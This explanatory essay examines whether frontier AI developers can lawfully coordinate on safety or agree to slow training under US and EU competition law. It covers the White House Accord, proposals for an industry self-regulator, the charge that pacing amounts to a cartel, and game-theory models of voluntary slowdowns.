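Developers can probably share safety findings and write common tests under existing competition law, but a private agreement to train more slowly would be legally dangerous in the United States and the EU. Such an agreement might reduce racing, but it might also protect the companies that sign it from competition, so its terms and enforcement matter more than its stated purpose.

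### Why would rivals agree to slow down?

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers without making the world much safer, but if all its rivals slow down too, none loses ground. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) gives an example of what happens without an agreement. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

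In September 2026, Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". These could include limits on training compute or on the use of AI to improve AI, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

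Courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals to slow development because the rivals can profit by all doing less. Suppose four developers each spend $40 billion a year, largely to keep up with one another. If they all agree to spend a quarter less, together they save $40 billion a year, and their customers wait longer for better models. They would have this financial motive even if the slowdown did nothing for safety.

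### The White House Accord

The most prominent joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company commits to four layers of control:

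1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

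The companies will also meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". The text leaves open whether governments should later turn the four layers into law.

The voluntary accord sets no speed limit or penalties. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not create a common auditor or choose a testing method, so two companies could both comply while using very different tests. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary hostile to the leading companies, adds that the 308-word document has no deadlines and that every signatory already had all four layers.

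Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Of the six developers within 180 days of the frontier, Amazon and Moonshot are therefore outside it.

The planned meetings could affect competition more than the four layers do. If Congress later adopts the signatories' standards, those companies will have shaped the rules for everyone else. AI Central expects mid-sized companies and developers of open-weight models to bear the full cost of building structures that the signatories already have. That cost is small compared with the cost of training, so a bigger danger for outsiders is a detailed standard that happens to suit the signatories' methods. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan,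 2026) reported that smaller developers were already unhappy in August about a federal AI rulebook that the government kept private.

### A regulator that the industry runs

Some people have proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American brokers. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join. FINRA writes rules of conduct, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

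An AI version would require frontier developers to join and pay fees. It could hire experts at industry salaries and update its tests faster than Congress can pass a law. Fees could rise with revenue, so small developers would not face a fixed cost.

The plan depends heavily on a government agency filling the SEC's role. Karpf argues that supervisors who work inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He compares evaluators without that backing to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also expects poorly paid evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the companies they examine.

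Government backing also matters for competition law, because a body that certifies AI models would legally look much more like an ordinary agreement among competitors if no agency supervised it. Even a body with legal authority must follow fair procedures. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wires to two nonmember Texas brokers without giving the brokers a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this violated antitrust law, even though federal law gave the exchange power to regulate its members. An AI body that could refuse to certify an outsider's model would likewise need to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

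### What US and EU law allow

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat some agreements, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification.

Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks that judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were not their customers. But companies that lose an antitrust case can owe three times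 the damage they caused, so their lawyers may advise against even an agreement that a court would probably uphold.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. But the Act generally does not protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. Developers could therefore use it to study alignment together, but not to limit one another's training runs.

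Companies also lack official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, and have since asked for advice on replacing them. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm from this uncertainty is invisible because it consists of projects that companies never start.

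In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and expressly mentions those that limit "technical development". An agreement can still be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
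- It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Whether competitors can legally agree to limit what they make can depend on whether the agreement raises standards, as two European cases show. In 1999, the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to stop selling their least efficient models, because the savings on electricity and the reduction in pollution outweighed the loss of choice. But in 2021, it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel.

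### Three kinds of agreement

Sharing safety findings is the easiest form of coordination to defend. In 2014, American antitrust agencies stated that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for AI. For example, a developer could warn its rivals about a prompt that defeats their bioweapons filters, as long as it did not discuss prices or release dates. EU law similarly restricts sharing commercially sensitive information.

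Outsiders benefit if they receive the findings too, but without them their products may be less safe than the members' and they may lose customers as a result. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes this worry about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Publishing every weakness would help attackers, so a reasonable compromise is to share findings with any developer that can keep them secure.

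A common testing standard is also likely to be lawful if outsiders can help write it and no company has to use it. American courts would normally apply the rule of reason. A 2004 amendment extended the protections of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. EU guidelines allow standards that are open, transparent, voluntary and available to everyone on fair terms.

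A standard can still hurt outsiders, because a company that helps set the pass mark also influences when its rivals can release their models, at least if customers come to demand the test. It can also help small developers, which no longer have to design their own tests or persuade each customer that those tests are good enough. Members should stay free to exceed the standard, since the German carmakers broke the law by agreeing not to.

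An agreed limit on training speed is much harder to defend. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk but also little assurance. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one company's failed test still makes its rivals pause. A formal agreement between the companies might be illegal per se. Features such as verification and penalties for cheating would make the agreement effective, but they would also help prove that it existed.

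In the EU, a speed limit would restrict technical development, so the companies would have to meet all four conditions. They could cite a lower risk of catastrophe as the benefit, but they would find it harder to show that a private agreement was indispensable if a government could set the same limit by law.

An agreement to slow training would usually help developers outside it, because they could keep training and catch up. This would increase the number of developers near the frontier and weaken the agreement. Members might then try to restrain outsiders too, for instance by asking cloud companies not to rent them chips, which would be much closer to an illegal boycott.

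| Agreement | US law | EU law | Effect on developers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Usually lawful if technical | Usually lawful if technical | Safer products if they get the findings, a disadvantage if they don't |
| Common testing standard | Rule of reason | Usually lawful if open and voluntary | Cheaper testing, but perhaps a test that favours the members |
| Limit on training speed | Possibly illegal per se | Lawful only if it meets the four conditions | A chance to catch up, unless the members can shut them out |

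According to Felstead, the cleanest solution to the legal problem would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds. Developers that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring. Amodei's later principles for legislation would also replace a private agreement with public rules.

### The cartel charge

The American Conservative argues that pacing would let unprofitable companies cut their spending without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. It compares the plan to a Depression-era proposal by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for trade associations to keep prices high. It also cites railway cartels, which lobbied for public rates so that no member could secretly charge less. On this view, evaluators who check whether every company is pacing would similarly keep members of an AI cartel from secretly breaking their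 agreement.

Officials have been sceptical too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law already permits it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

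It has also been unclear how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei wrote of a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, but by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026). A lawsuit filed in September already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

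One reply is that a slowdown is an odd way for leading companies to entrench themselves, because it gives followers time to catch up. This argument holds only if followers stay free to train models. The American Conservative suspects they would not, since Amodei also wants export controls and eventual coordination with China, which could restrain Chinese developers.

Defenders of pacing can also point out that Amodei considers regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective way to pace development. Under such a law, officials would set the limits and could remove them, whereas a cartel's members set their own. Companies could train more slowly and still compete on price, so a pacing agreement that also covered prices or customers would be strong evidence of a cartel.

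Neither reply removes the profit motive. A slowdown could make the world safer and the companies richer. The profit motive is a good reason to let governments control the terms of a slowdown, but it does not show that the danger is invented.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts and found that almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that if agencies let safety excuse a loss of competition, companies would soon offer many other social goals as excuses.

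### Slowing down without an agreement

The Sherman Act's ban covers agreements, so companies can generally slow down independently, even if each does so partly because it expects the others to follow. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down in this way.

In the model, each of two companies chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, as researchers learn more. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold, but once either goes above it, a disaster can end both companies' profits. Each company's profits grow at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed.

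The companies can keep pace with each other by advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises. If one pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up, so neither can expect to keep a lead. But they can also get stuck racing, because the danger depends only on the more advanced company, and slowing down does little good if the rival keeps going.

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and safety advances half as fast as a racing company. Both companies' profits grow at 10% a year if they race and 5% if they pace, so pacing is better for both if racing brings a yearly hazard above 5%. This matches the paper's condition of (1 − g)(α − β). Racing can persist above 5% because each company expects the other to race. Racing stops being stable at a hazard of about 15%, or (1 − g)α, where a company with a lead would rather slow down even if its rival didn't.

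The table applies these limits, assuming that the hazard is constant above the threshold.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Safety advances half as fast as racing | Safety advances four-fifths as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Race | Race |
| 4% | Race | Either |
| 10% | Either | Pace |
| 20% | Pace | Pace |

Faster safety research therefore makes voluntary pacing easier. But if safety advanced half as fast, the companies in this example would race at a 4% yearly risk of disaster, a risk most people would find unacceptable. The model includes only the companies' lost profits. If the companies also cared about harm to the public, they would pace at lower levels of risk.

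Where either outcome is possible, a public statement might help by persuading each company that the other will slow down. Secrecy makes this harder. When companies can hide new capabilities until release, as real developers do, each can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so each is more tempted not to slow down.

### When rivals cannot see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. In their model, the danger comes only from developing the technology, not from using what already exists, so it ends once both companies have stopped.

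Competing developers will go only so far if each can see immediately when the other stops. Suppose two companies share a market equally, and one extra month of work by either would raise its share from 50% to 51%. That is a 2% gain, so continuing is worthwhile only while the hazard is below 2% a month. When the hazard reaches that level, a company that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

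This can fail if news of a stop arrives late. If detection is very slow, both companies may race forever, which makes disaster certain. With faster detection, they always stop eventually, but each prefers to stop second, so it waits for proof that the other has stopped. Under certain conditions, the average overshoot of the limit has an upper bound roughly proportional to the average delay, so halving the delay would roughly halve that bound.

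The outcome also depends on trust, because each company may suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low, even two sensible companies race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race forever. If it is high, they are very unlikely to race forever.

When companies trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can do harm. If detection becomes somewhat faster, each company may lose little by waiting for the other to stop first, and then both will no longer stop at once. Only much faster detection makes that outcome possible again. An inspection system that takes weeks to confirm a pause could therefore be worse than no system, though this result depends on companies being unable to restart.

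### What if there are more than two?

Both papers focus on two companies, so they do not establish how adding more would change the chance of a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for a limit in *Racing to Ruin* extends to more companies when each can see the others stop. The limit might rise as companies are added. In an extension of the market-share example, two companies stop when the hazard reaches 2% a month, four stop at 3%, and twelve stop at about 3.7%, because a company with a small share has proportionally more to gain by taking customers from the others.

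More companies would probably also make it harder to confirm that everyone had stopped. If detecting each stop takes one month on average and the delays are independent, the average wait for the last confirmation is one month with one rival, 1.8 months with three and 3.0 months with eleven. Companies would also have less reason to trust that all their rivals were willing to stop. If each rival has a 95% chance of being willing, the chance that all of them are is 86% with three rivals and 57% with eleven.

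In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the effect of an extra company on pacing is less clear, because it depends on how that company affects the others' profits. If a third company took over some of the existing rivalry, the incentives could stay much the same. If it added as much rivalry as the second did, the profits of the three companies in the example would shrink by 10% a year when they all raced. They would then have more to gain from slowing down together, but there would also be one more company to persuade.
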